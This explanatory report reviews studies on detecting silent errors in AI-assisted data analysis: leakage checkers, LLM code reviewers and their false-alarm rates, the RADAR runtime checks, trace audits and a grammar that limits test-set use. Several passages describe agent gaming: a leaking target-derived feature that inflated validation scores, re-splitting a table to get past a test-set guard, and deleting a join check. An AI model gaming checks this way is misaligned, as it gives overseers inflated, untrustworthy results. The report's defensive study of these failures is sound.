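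In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten expert scientists analysing their own tissue images with Anthropic's Claude Science, running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The researchers recorded 104 brief glances at results or other evidence, 75 close inspections and 22 returns to something already inspected. Participants consulted images in 101 recorded moments and code in 31. A second AI checked the work and flagged possible errors, but in 13 of the 18 moments when participants consulted its comments, they only glanced at them.

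Expert knowledge could help scientists confirm a problem, but it could also help them explain one away. One scientist confirmed that a warning about a marker was right, because the antibody for it had run out during the experiment. Another saw unusually large cells and said, "Okay, these are just big cells." They looked large because the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing cell boundaries. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same scientist named large cells as a reason to doubt a result. The scientist knew the warning sign but still missed the error, because tissue does vary and natural variation offered an innocent explanation.

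Getting the right view of a result could also take work. One participant took 24 minutes, counting from the first failed attempt, to open the agent's result in a familiar image viewer. Hugie and colleagues didn't check whether the analyses were correct, so they don't know how many errors the scientists missed.

These errors are harder to notice for people without technical training. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals written accounts of eight analyses by Llama 3.1 70B, an old model, but not the code. The participants knew that the AI often made mistakes, and the best three reviewers earned a bonus. They still did not consistently find any of the flaws, and all of them missed some that were serious enough to cause a bad decision.

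They overlooked missing steps more often than explicit mistakes. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although noticing this takes knowledge of marketing, not statistics. Many methodological errors are omissions, such as a control variable left out or an assumption never tested, so there is nothing on the page to question.

Clearer formatting helped people notice one simple flaw. The task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the original text, and eight of nine did when the account listed each step separately. When the list also offered alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. The extra technical detail may have distracted people, but the groups are too small for firm conclusions.

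### Trust in a fluent explanation

Explanations can raise trust without making people better at finding errors. All ten scientists in the tissue study said they would need to see the result as well as an explanation and code. Yet they rated the effect of the agent's explanations on their trust at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and those who had seen the code rated its effect at 3.6. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that explanations placed beside the relevant lines of code raised trust compared with no explanation. Neither result shows that people could tell when the AI was wrong.

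In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones only 49% of the time. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. The programmers were about as confident when judging incorrect assertions as correct ones, so their confidence was little help in deciding which judgements to recheck.

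## Finding errors by reading the code

People often misjudge the code they read, so software can do some of the reading for them. One method uses fixed rules to trace how data moves through a script, and another asks a language model to find errors in it. Neither method requires running the script, so both can catch a mistake before it affects the results.

### Tracing data through a script

Scaling before the split takes four lines:

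```
X_scaled = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)                       # line 1
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_scaled, y)   # line 2
model.fit(X_train, y_train)                                        # line 3
model.score(X_test, y_test)                                        # line 4
```

A data-flow analysis records which variable comes from which, then looks for forbidden paths:

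1. Line 3 fits the model, so `X_train` is training data. Line 4 scores it, so `X_test` is test data.
2. Line 2 makes both of them from `X_scaled`.
3. Line 1 makes `X_scaled` from the full table `X`, using means and spreads computed from all its rows.
4. The training data therefore contains information from test rows, and the analysis flags the path from `X` through the scaler to the split.

If the split came first and the scaler were fitted on `X_train` alone, no path would lead from the test rows to line 3.

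Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues introduced this approach to leakage in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022). They went through the documentation of five Python libraries and labelled functions by what they do to rows. Replacing blanks with a fixed value treats each row separately, which is harmless. Computing a mean combines rows, and oversampling copies them. Their checker uses these labels to look for three types of leakage: preprocessing before the split, overlap between training and test rows, and repeated use of one test set. It detects the third type by counting how often the notebook uses its evaluation data. If every model is evaluated on data that the notebook uses more than once, the checker raises an alarm because no independent test set is left.

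Yang and colleagues compared the checker with hand labels on 100 randomly chosen GitHub notebooks. It could process 94 of them and raised 41 alarms, 40 of which were correct, for a precision of 97.6%. But those 94 notebooks contained 59 leaks, so its recall was only 67.8%. Later work usually cites its accuracy of 92.9%, which is calculated over 282 answers, one per notebook for each of three types of leakage. A checker that never raised an alarm would have got 223 of those answers right, or 79%.

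Many of the 19 misses had mundane causes, such as unsupported libraries (six) or notebooks that saved a model to a file and reloaded it (three). The true recall may be somewhat lower than 67.8%, because the team rechecked only the notebooks where the checker and the hand labels disagreed. The recheck corrected the labels of seven notebooks, but it couldn't reveal leaks that both the checker and the labellers had missed.

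The checker takes about three seconds per notebook, so the team could run it on 107,603 notebooks from repositories created in September 2021. It flagged 29.6% of the notebooks, including 16.2% of tutorials and 33.0% of course assignments.

Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector 2.0*, put the same analysis into Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, where it highlights the same three types of leak in the user's notebook. They didn't measure its accuracy separately and rely on the 2022 figures. Their main addition is automatic repair. If the notebook scales the data before splitting it, the tool moves the split earlier. If the notebook uses a test set repeatedly, the tool inserts a call to a placeholder function, `load_test_data()`, and someone still has to find fresh test rows, because rearranging the code can't produce them. Truong and colleagues tried the tool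 on 31 files and with three student volunteers, which is too little to show how often its repairs are right.

### Sixty-six questions for a small model

Fixed rules require someone to label every library function. Instead, scicode-lint uses questions in plain English. Claude models wrote 66 of them, each about one kind of mistake, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, answers them about a user's file on a local computer. The question about scaling is whether the means and spreads come from data that includes test rows. It also lists exceptions, such as values the script loads from a settings file.

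On test files written for each question, the tool's answers were 97.7% accurate. Samsonau then tried it on less tidy code:

| Code | Who judged the alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generated scripts with 148 planted bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 85% |
| Labelled notebooks, preprocessing leakage | People | 65% | 100% |
| Labelled notebooks, repeated use of a test set | People | 80% | 18% |
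| Labelled notebooks, overlap | People | none found | 0% |
| Code from 38 papers, used to refine the questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | not measured |
| Code from 35 held-out papers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | not measured |

The labelled notebooks come from Yang and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison between their data-flow checker and the language model. The language model found every case of preprocessing leakage, with about one false alarm for every two leaks. The checker raised only 15 alarms for the 20 labelled cases of this type, so it missed at least five. The checker did better on overlap, raising seven alarms for eight cases, while the language model found none.

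### Why 97.7% became 54%

Part of this fall comes from comparing two different measures. The 97.7% is the share of all answers that were right, on test files where correct and faulty code are both common. The 54% is the share of alarms that were right, on files where most of the 66 mistakes don't occur. The first set of papers had 119 files, so checking each file for all 66 mistakes gives 7,854 answers. The tool raised 137 alarms, and the judge confirmed 85 of them. The 52 unconfirmed alarms are 38% of the alarms but less than 1% of all the answers.

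Real code is also harder to check than the tidy test files. Samsonau points to abstractions and library idioms that the test files lack, and to fragments that make no sense out of context. For instance, if one file splits the data and another scales it, a tool that reads only the second can't tell which rows the scaler receives.

Three rounds of refining the questions reduced false alarms on the first set of papers from 408 to 45 and raised precision from 20% to 62%, but also reduced valid findings from 116 to 85. Precision dropped to 54% on the held-out papers, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the code used for refinement.

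Precision was lowest for findings rated critical, a group that includes leakage. Only 5 of those 21 findings (24%) were valid, compared with 68% of findings rated high and 72% of those rated medium. The high and medium groups include problems that aren't methodological errors, such as slow loops and scripts that fail on a computer without a graphics card. The overall precision therefore overstates how well the tool finds silent errors.

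### Asking what is wrong

A user without a list of 66 questions might just ask a model to find the problems. Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Pitfalls*, did this with 20 short machine learning scripts, each written to contain one known mistake. They tested GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4, and three freely downloadable models, CodeQwen, DeepSeek Coder and Code Llama. All four are now very old. These are the shares of attempts in which the models spotted the mistake:

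| Mistake | Copilot | Average of the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as the only metric for a rare outcome | 100% | 87% |
| Several models scored on one test set | 100% | 85% |
| No test set | 100% | 73% |
| Time order ignored in the split | 100% | 25% |
| Scaling before the split | 100% | 8% |
| Choosing features before the split | 0% | 4% |
| Filling in missing values before the split | 0% | 4% |
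| Adding artificial rows before the split | 0% | 4% |
| Same patient in training and test sets | 0% | 3% |
| All 20 mistakes | 50% | 34% |

The models were good at finding mistakes covered in the first weeks of a course but bad at finding most kinds of leakage. Copilot found scaling before the split, which barely changed the scores in Roth's measurements. It missed the addition of artificial rows, which is similar to oversampling, the step that had the largest effect in those measurements. Copilot also gave the same answer in all five attempts at each script, so asking again would not have helped.

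In the script with repeated patients, the column of patient numbers could have been a clue to the error. Instead, the models often recommended deleting it because it didn't help the prediction. That advice is reasonable in itself, but it leaves the same patients on both sides of the split and removes the column needed to separate them.

These figures measure only recall. A model that recommends more metrics for every script would score 100% on a script that reports too few, whether or not it based that advice on the code. Each mistake was tested with one script, so a different script might have given a different result.

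The nearest equivalent test with 2026 models uses descriptions of experiments instead of code. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw, typically changing 2% of the text. Models saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder version both times, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs.

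That is a good result on a deliberately hard set, since the team had removed the easiest pairs and human reviewers considered only about 86% of the rest valid. But a code reviewer usually has no sound version to compare with the flawed one. When Opus 5 rated each description separately, it rated the original higher in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 2.8% of the flaws involve leakage, so the benchmark provides little direct evidence of how well these models would spot the mistakes that Copilot missed.

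The models often noticed the flaw but excused it. One preferred a design with a "minor supervision leak" because the leak was disclosed, and another took common practice as proof that a method was sound. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for. This supports asking a specific question, such as "does any step before the split use test rows?", rather than "is anything wrong?"

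### A checker inside an agent

An agent can make that narrower check before every run. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system for Kaggle competitions that does this. The system extracts a script's data-preparation code and passes it to a language model, which looks for leakage and rewrites the code if it finds any. In the paper's example, the original script filled in missing ages with the median of the training and test rows together, and the rewritten version used the median of the training rows alone.

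The published measurement of the checker's effect covers one competition. With the checker off, the agent's refinements raised accuracy on its own validation rows from 81.9% to 86.8%, while accuracy on the real test set fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. The agent had built a feature from the target, which the test set doesn't contain. The comparison shows how much one leak can lower test accuracy, but not how many leaks the checker catches or how often it rewrites sound code. Because the checker reads only the data preparation code, it can't catch a script that later chooses a model by its test score.

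### When most code is sound

Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than real ones if leaks are rare. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 files leak, and that a detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the clean files:

- Of the 50 files that leak, it flags 0.90 × 50 = 45.
- Of the 950 clean files, it flags 0.05 × 950 = 47.5, or about 48.

Slightly more than half of its alarms are false. The same detector looks much better on worse code:

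| Files that leak | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 30% | 270 | 35 | 89% |

A checker's precision on one collection of code doesn't carry over to another. The data-flow checker was right in 40 of its 41 alarms on a set of notebooks, roughly 40% of which had a leak. At least half of its alarms were wrong on the agents' submissions that Trofimova and colleagues examined, partly because leaks were much rarer there and partly because it flagged sound code more often.

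Language models that review whole programs can have false-alarm rates far higher than 5%. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra read solutions to steps of scientific computing problems, all written by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In a single reading, it flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. At those rates, reviewing 1,000 programs, 5% of them defective, would produce about 31 correct alarms and 188 false ones. Programs counted as defective if they failed a scientist's numerical tests, so the defects include ordinary logic bugs as well as methodological errors.

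Reading each program eight times, and flagging it if any reading raised an alarm, increased recall to 72.8% and the false-alarm rate to 36.0%. The extra readings added more to the false-alarm rate than to recall. The wording of the task had an even larger effect. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem instead of the step in question, eight readings flagged 68.7% of the correct programs. Some objections were that the step didn't solve the whole problem.

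Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found a similar rate for short general-purpose programs. Six models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct when asked for an explanation and a fix along with their verdict. This raised false rejections by 5.4 percentage points over asking for a verdict alone.

Some of these false alarms may be real errors. Counterexamples revealed defects in 79 programs that had passed Farrag's own check of the labels, and some of the "correct" code that Dong's auditor flagged did depart from its instructions. The benchmark's tests can also reject sound code.

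### Bugs in human research code

AI reviewers have found real errors that human reviewers missed. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), Lee, Szegda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. The AI reviewers could run code as well as read it, so the results don't show what they could find by reading alone.

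In one project, an epidemic model was supposed to return recovered people to the susceptible group as their immunity faded. The number returning should have depended on the size of the recovered group, but the code used the number currently infected. The code ran without an error, and the students and the instructor missed the mistake, but all four versions of the AI reviewer found it. Their fixes were less reliable. A related line failed to subtract the returning people from the recovered group. Two versions noticed this, and a third proposed a correction that would also have subtracted people who had just recovered.

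Another project compared epidemic models with and without immigration. The code defined the new equations but never rebuilt the model with them, so both sides of the comparison almost certainly used the old ones. Only the reviewer without special instructions caught this. The other three had a checklist of good statistical practice, which helped them find more problems with the choice of method but drew their attention away from bugs like this one. Asking a model about specific problems helps it find them but can make it miss others, so it makes sense to run an open-ended review as well.

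The AI reviewers raised only 32% to 36% of the points in the human reviews, and most of the points they made weren't in those reviews. Lee and colleagues verified selected cases by hand but didn't measure how many of these additional points were wrong. The human reviewers were better at noticing that a conclusion didn't follow or that a model was unsuitable for the question.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and several said the AI reviewers were better at checking the code. These were individual comments, not a measured rate. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites the strongest evidence, an earlier study in which authors confirmed discrepancies between their papers and their materials and fixed the errors in their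 code. It also warns that a mistake in the audit can make a correct paper appear wrong.

Such a warning needs a false-alarm rate, but there is little data on that rate for research code written by people. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured how often AI reviewers' flags on clean copies of papers were clearly false. The share was below 9% for most reviewers on astrophysics papers, and ranged up to 22.7% for the commercial models on machine learning papers. These figures are shares of flags, not the share of sound papers that received a false flag, so they can't replace the 5% in the example above. They also exclude flags that the judges considered ambiguous.

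AI reviewers also check analysis code that other AI systems wrote. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds published finance studies and uses an AI auditor to inspect each new implementation. In the first round, the auditor reported errors serious enough to make the estimates unreliable for 49 of roughly 315 papers. The system had to fix those errors before it could continue. After the last round, 108 less severe but still serious findings remained open, 14 of which could change an estimate.

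### What the script leaves out

The `support_calls` column from the cancellation example leaks if it includes calls made after the prediction date. Two companies could run the same script, one with a database that stops the count on that date and the other with a database that doesn't. A reviewer who sees only the script has to give both companies the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them. A more capable model reviewing the script would have the same problem, because the code doesn't show when the column's values were recorded.

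A language model might well flag a column called `days_since_cancellation` because of its name, whereas a data-flow rule treats it like any other column. But the flag would be only a guess about the database. Yang and colleagues deliberately designed their checker not to look for such features, or for splits that ignore time order or other links between rows, because judging them requires knowing what the data means.

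Missing information seems to limit the review of ordinary programs too. In another part of the study, Dong collected 57 defective programs that none of three families of AI auditor had flagged, despite repeated readings. Two AI raters agreed that in 44 of them, the written specification left unclear what the program should do. The exact share is uncertain because one of the raters was the agent that had run the study, and the rating wasn't planned in advance.

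A reviewer with a data dictionary, which lists what each column means and when the database fills it, could tell the two companies apart. Without one, the most useful thing a reviewer can do is ask whoever maintains the database whether the count of support calls stops on the prediction date.

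## Finding and blocking errors while the code runs

Running a script shows what a column contains, although the code doesn't show when the database fills that column. Running it also shows how many rows a join returns and how much the model's score depends on each feature. An analyst can compare these results with what they should be. Software can automate some of these comparisons and stop an agent before it builds on a faulty table.

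### Checks an analyst can add

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Row counts and totals before and after a join | Repeated and lost rows | A join on the wrong key that still matches one row to one |
| Value ranges | Missing-value codes, large unit errors | Wrong values that look normal, such as weekly income read as monthly |
| Shuffling the target | Steps that use test labels, such as target encoding on all rows | Proxies already in the data |
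| Removing the strongest feature | A model that depends on one proxy | Several weak proxies |
| Testing on a later period | Patterns that don't last, features that are blank when the prediction is due | Leaks that the later records also contain |
| Simulated data with a known answer | Faulty formulas and estimates | Complications that nobody simulated |
| A second, independent program | Slips in one of the programs | Assumptions that both programs make |

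Checks on joins and ranges are cheap enough to run every time. In Python, one extra argument turns the faulty join of orders and tickets into a crash:

```
# silent: each order appears once per ticket
joined = orders.merge(tickets, on="customer")

# raises an exception if a customer has several rows in tickets
joined = orders.merge(tickets, on="customer", validate="many_to_one")
```

The exception gives an agent the error message it would otherwise lack. The agent still has to repair the join by first totalling the tickets for each customer, rather than by deleting the argument.

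### Three checks on the cancellation model

Suppose last year's table has 1,000 customers, 100 of whom cancelled, and the model again uses "days since cancellation". Its AUC is almost 1.

The analyst shuffles the `cancelled` column, so that 100 random customers now carry the label, and reruns the whole script. About 10% of the 100 rows with a filled "days since cancellation" cell now have the label, as do about 10% of the 900 rows with a blank cell. The "days since cancellation" column no longer predicts the label, so the AUC falls to about 0.5, as it would in a sound analysis. The check misses the leak because shuffling breaks a proxy's link to the target just as it breaks a genuine predictor's.

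Next, the analyst restores the real labels and removes the strongest feature. The AUC falls from almost 1 to, say, 0.70. The drop makes that column worth checking, but it doesn't prove there was a leak, since losing a good feature also lowers the score. The analyst can then ask whoever maintains the billing system when it fills that column.

Testing on a later period exposes this error only if the table was saved before that period began. If the company tests the model on January's customers with a table exported in February, the billing system has already filled the column for everyone who left in January, so the score stays near perfect. The company should instead save a copy of the table on 1 January, predict from that copy and check at the end of the month who cancelled. The column is blank in that copy for every current customer, so the model fails to identify any of the customers who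 cancel.

Target shuffling also missed leakage in a real dataset. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) predicted three-year survival from 2,015 samples in 14 ovarian cancer studies, with and without three leaking features, one of which was the outcome with random noise added. The leaking features raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.810, but both versions averaged about 0.51 on shuffled outcomes.

A scan of individual features also missed the noisy copy of the outcome. The copy scored 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 for predicting survival by itself, far below the alarm threshold of 0.9. A joint test of all the features did flag the leaky version. But in Korkmaz's simulations, that test also flagged sound data when they contained a real pattern, so an alarm from it is only a reason to look further.

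### What shuffling does reveal

Shuffling the target is a good way to expose steps that use labels they shouldn't. In the earlier coin-flip example, target encoding on all rows gave 75% accuracy on unpredictable labels. An analyst who shuffled real labels, reran a script with the same error and got 75% instead of 50% would know something was wrong.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a teaching example with 60 cases and random labels. Selecting features using all 60 cases before cross-validation yields 56 correct predictions (93.3%), compared with 31 (51.7%) when features are selected afresh within each training set.

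The shuffle has to come before every step that uses the labels:

```
# wrong: city_rate still comes from the real labels
df["city_rate"] = df.groupby("city")["cancelled"].transform("mean")
df["cancelled"] = rng.permutation(df["cancelled"])

# right: shuffle first, then rerun every step
df["cancelled"] = rng.permutation(df["cancelled"])
df["city_rate"] = df.groupby("city")["cancelled"].transform("mean")
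```

The "right" version here still contains the encoding mistake, but the mistake now shows up in the score. In the other version, the shuffled labels are unrelated to `city_rate`, so the score falls to chance and the script looks sound. The same happens if an analyst shuffles only the training labels, as *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, suggests. A model trained on random labels can't learn to use the encoded column, even though that column contains the test labels.

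Steps that use the labels are easy to overlook in a shuffling test. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) describes an analysis that balanced its folds so that each had a similar share of people with depression. Keeping those folds fixed while shuffling the labels gave an average AUC of 0.471, and rebuilding them after each shuffle brought it to about 0.5. Leaving out a larger step did more harm in simulated data without any effect, where a test that didn't repeat the choice among eight candidate models reported an effect 24% of the time instead of the expected 5% or so.

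One shuffle isn't enough, either. With 200 test customers, of whom 20 cancelled, luck typically moves the AUC up or down by about 0.07. The average of many shuffles is more reliable, but each one requires refitting the model. Korkmaz estimates that refitting for 200 shuffles per dataset would have raised the running time of the simulations from 75 minutes to over 100 hours. Comparing one fitted model's predictions with shuffled labels is much faster, but then the score falls to chance whether or not the earlier steps contain errors.

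A fall to chance after shuffling is therefore only weak evidence against leaks that shuffling can't detect. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* states that such a result "does not certify" the absence of leakage.

### Known answers and second programs

An analysis that estimates an effect may have no test score to check, but it can be run on simulated data where the true effect is known. The subscription company could simulate 10,000 customers, make those who pay monthly twice as likely to cancel in any given month, and check whether the script reports a hazard ratio near 2. It should also give some customers two rows if the real table does, and test the script on data with no effect.

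*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* simulated datasets with no effect for a common kind of health study, which records a few dozen people for weeks and cuts each recording into many short windows. Treating every window as a separate case produced a significant result in 70% to 80% of these datasets, compared with 2.5% to 10% for a test that treated each person as one case. On real data, the window-level code might well run without crashing, and nobody would know the right answer to check its result against.

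Code can also be checked against a second program written for the same task, which doesn't require simulated data. Nogueira and colleagues note that language models could make this old idea affordable, because writing several versions of a program used to be the main expense. *Responsible AI and Algorithmic Adoption in Methodology Development for National Statistical Offices* (2026) gives an example. A statistician specified the method in advance and had an AI assistant write it in R, then used a separate session of the same kind of assistant to review the code. For a stronger test, the statistician rewrote the fitting routine in a different language with a different library and ran it on fresh simulated data. The paper still describes this as one person's use of AI, not an independent audit.

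Running two programs also takes more computing time. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) timed eight implementations of the same training job and concluded that running a second takes about as long as running the first. That doesn't include the work of finding which program is wrong when they disagree.

A second program would also fail to expose the leak in the cancellation model, because both programs would rely on "days since cancellation" and score almost 1. Comparing each cell with human-prepared data, as in the survey benchmark, can expose errors in the table itself, but someone has to prepare those data first.

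### Rejecting operations that conflict with the data

Analysts have to remember to run such checks. RADAR, which Yan and colleagues presented in September 2026, runs some of them whenever an agent proposes an operation.

Yan and colleagues developed the system from their audit of the agent DS-STAR, in which 405 of the 580 runs that scored zero (69.8%) had returned a wrong result that looked normal. They sorted these runs by main fault: wrong scope or selection of data (the most common), wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output, or fabricated or unsupported data.

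RADAR tries to catch such faults by keeping a record of what the data contain:

1. It profiles the available files before the analysis starts. For each part of a file, it notes the columns and some of the values, and whether it has inspected all of the contents or only a sample.
2. The agent then works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running an SQL query or submitting an answer. For a query, it has to declare the input tables and name the output.
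3. RADAR records what each operation returns, including the columns and the number of rows.
4. Before running a query, it compares the query with these records. If they conflict, it rejects the query and tells the agent why, with hints for a revision.

The task with two top-five rankings shows how this works. DS-STAR had merged the lists without saying which rows belonged together. RADAR's records show that both inputs have five rows, so a join without a pairing rule would produce 5 × 5 = 25. In simplified SQL:

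```
-- rejected: pairs every row with every row, 25 in all
SELECT * FROM top_a, top_b

-- accepted: pairs first with first and second with second, 5 in all
SELECT * FROM top_a JOIN top_b ON top_a.rank = top_b.rank
```

If the agent really wants every combination, it can say so explicitly.

RADAR also checks filters. Suppose a query selects rows where the country is "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Without this check, the query would run and return nothing. RADAR rejects it and lists the column's values, but only if it has already read all of them. If it has read only a sample, it lets the query run, because "United States" might occur further down.

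RADAR warns the agent about some results instead of rejecting them. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR reports on the values involved and lets the agent decide, since an empty result can be correct. In one task, a join dropped a year that was missing from one table. RADAR didn't block the join, but its record of an earlier inspection showed the gap, and the agent repaired the result.

Yan and colleagues compared the two systems on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

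| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Runs that delivered nothing | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Silent errors fell by 28.6%. Based on the percentages, wrong transformations fell from about 120 to 38, which accounts for most of the improvement. Errors in scope or selection fell only from about 171 to 161 and make up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

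Scope errors barely improved because the query often doesn't conflict with the data. In the coffee-chain task, the agent had to count customers who held Bronze status on 21 August. A query for current Bronze customers uses a real column and a value that occurs in it, so checking the query against the data would not reveal the error. The need for the older tiers is clear only from the question, which RADAR leaves the agent to interpret.

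RADAR's checks also depend on evidence from its initial exploration of the files. Without that exploration, silent errors rose from 289 to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR's total, even though the runtime checks were still active. With the exploration but without the checks, feedback and repairs, there were 377, 88 more than with the full system. The checks on joins and filters also need SQL that RADAR can analyse. One of the eight operations runs arbitrary Python, so an agent could presumably make the same faulty join there without triggering the rule.

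These checks needn't make an agent slower or more expensive. On one benchmark, RADAR averaged 89 seconds per task, against 307 for DS-STAR, and cost a third as much. With the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, RADAR scored 0.738 on that benchmark and DS-STAR scored 0.530, so the advantage isn't limited to one model. However, RADAR scored 5.5 points lower than DS-STAR on the easy tasks in another benchmark.

### Comparing the computation with the request

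A wrong computation can give the right answer. Suppose the subscription company asks which region earns more per customer, leaving out trial accounts, which pay nothing. The North has 100 paying customers who bring in £3,000, or £30 each. The South has 100 who bring in £2,000, or £20 each. An agent forgets to leave out the North's 20 trial accounts and gets £25 for the North, but still correctly picks the North. If the North later has 60 trial accounts, the same query gives £18.75 for the North, and the agent wrongly picks the South.

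Trace auditing compares the computation that the agent ran with the one that the request calls for, whereas scoring only the answer would count the first result as a success. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* proposes an "execution contract" for this purpose, a structured record of the tables, join keys, filters, groups and formula that the agent intends to use. A program can then check whether the query contains the filter on trial accounts listed in the contract, and whether the final answer matches what the query returned.

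The published test used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 100 database questions. It compared each query with a reference query, looking for missing filters, wrong joins and similar differences. The model wrote SQL directly, after a short summary of the steps, or after a full contract:

| | SQL only | Summary first | Contract first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Correct answers whose query failed the audit | 11 | 13 | 11 |
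| Queries that passed the audit | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| Passing queries with a correct answer | 9 | 9 | 13 |

About half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the audit. That share overstates how often the model was right by luck, because the checker can reject a valid query that is written differently from the reference. The samples are also small. For SQL only, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 31.5% to 76.9%, so the results don't show that writing a contract first helped.

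A bigger concern for anyone relying on such an audit is that only 31 of the 122 queries that passed gave a correct answer (last row of the table, calculated from the published counts). Some of the others may reflect ambiguous questions or faulty references, but an audit that compares only the main operations evidently lets many wrong results through. The test also relied on reference queries, which a company asking a new question won't have. The company would have to compare the query with the agent's own contract, and if both are based on the same misunderstanding of the request, they will agree.

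### A grammar for machine learning workflows

Another approach is to make certain mistakes impossible to run. Roth's *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* reduces the building and testing of a predictive model to eight operations and sets rules for how they fit together:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| `split` | Divides a table into training, validation and test rows |
| `cv` | Makes cross-validation folds without touching the test rows |
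| `prepare` | Scales columns, encodes categories and fills in missing values |
| `fit` | Trains a model |
| `predict` | Applies a model to data |
| `evaluate` | Scores a model on validation rows, as often as needed |
| `explain` | Shows which features matter to a model |
| `assess` | Scores a model on the test rows, once |

The separation of `evaluate` and `assess` is the main idea. Ordinary libraries let a program score any model on any rows. Roth's software, available for Python and R, blocks the second use of a test set:

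```
s = ml.split(customers, target="cancelled", seed=42)

model = ml.fit(s.train, "cancelled", algorithm="rf", seed=42)
ml.evaluate(model, s.valid)     # allowed any number of times

# s.dev contains the training and validation rows
final = ml.fit(s.dev, "cancelled", algorithm="rf", seed=42)
ml.assess(final, test=s.test)   # allowed once
ml.assess(model, test=s.test)   # PartitionError
```

When `split` divides a table, it computes a fingerprint from the contents of each part and stores it in a registry with a label such as "train" or "test". Every other operation except `predict` and `explain` looks up the fingerprint before running. `fit` rejects test rows and any table that isn't in the registry, which stops a program from choosing features on all the rows and then training on the result. `assess` accepts only test rows and marks them as used. The software stops a rejected call before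 computing a score, so an agent has no inflated score to report.

Some of the rules are more valuable than others. One requires programs to split the data before preparing them, but Roth's measurements suggest that breaking this rule often does no harm. Even scaling, encoding and compressing the columns of 2,047 datasets using all rows gave an AUC 0.007 lower than splitting the data first. The limit on test scores matters more, because choosing a model by its test score inflated the results.

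The guarantee is narrow. It covers a program that uses only the eight operations, in a single session, with one split and no hand-made features added beforehand. Outside those conditions, the software can miss a leak in several ways:

- Any change to the table before `split` is invisible. A column derived from the target passes, and so does "days since cancellation".
- Restarting the session clears the record of which test sets the program has used.
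- Splitting the same table again with a different seed produces a "new" test set.
- Tables with certain unusual column types can't be fingerprinted, so they bypass the checks.
- A user can switch the checks off, although this leaves a visible line in the code.

Splitting the table again is a particular risk with agents because it is an obvious way to get past the error message. The published conditions for `assess` don't include a check on which rows the model was trained on. An agent could therefore train a model, split the table again and score the same model on the new test set, even though the model may have been trained on most of those rows.

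The software leaves other choices to the analyst. It includes special versions of `split` for time-ordered data and for groups such as patients, but the analyst has to know when to use them. It also allows accuracy as the metric when only 1% of customers cancel. It counts calls to `evaluate` but does not limit them, so an analyst can still try too many models on the validation rows. A reader could at least use the count to see how many models were tried before one was chosen.

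Roth expects the rules to help as much with model-written code as with human-written code, but hasn't yet tested whether they help with either. A planned experiment would compare how often students introduce leaks when using this software and when using an ordinary library.

### Written specifications and required diagnostics

A program can check an analysis against the request only if somebody has written the request down precisely enough. For the cancellation model, part of a specification might look like this:

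| Written requirement | What a program can check |
|---|---|
| One row per customer | No customer number appears twice |
| No trial accounts | No row has the account type "trial" |
| Only facts known on the prediction date | No event behind a feature has a later date |
| A test on a saved copy of the table | The report includes the score and the date of the copy |
| Focus on customers the company could persuade to stay | Nothing, until somebody defines them |

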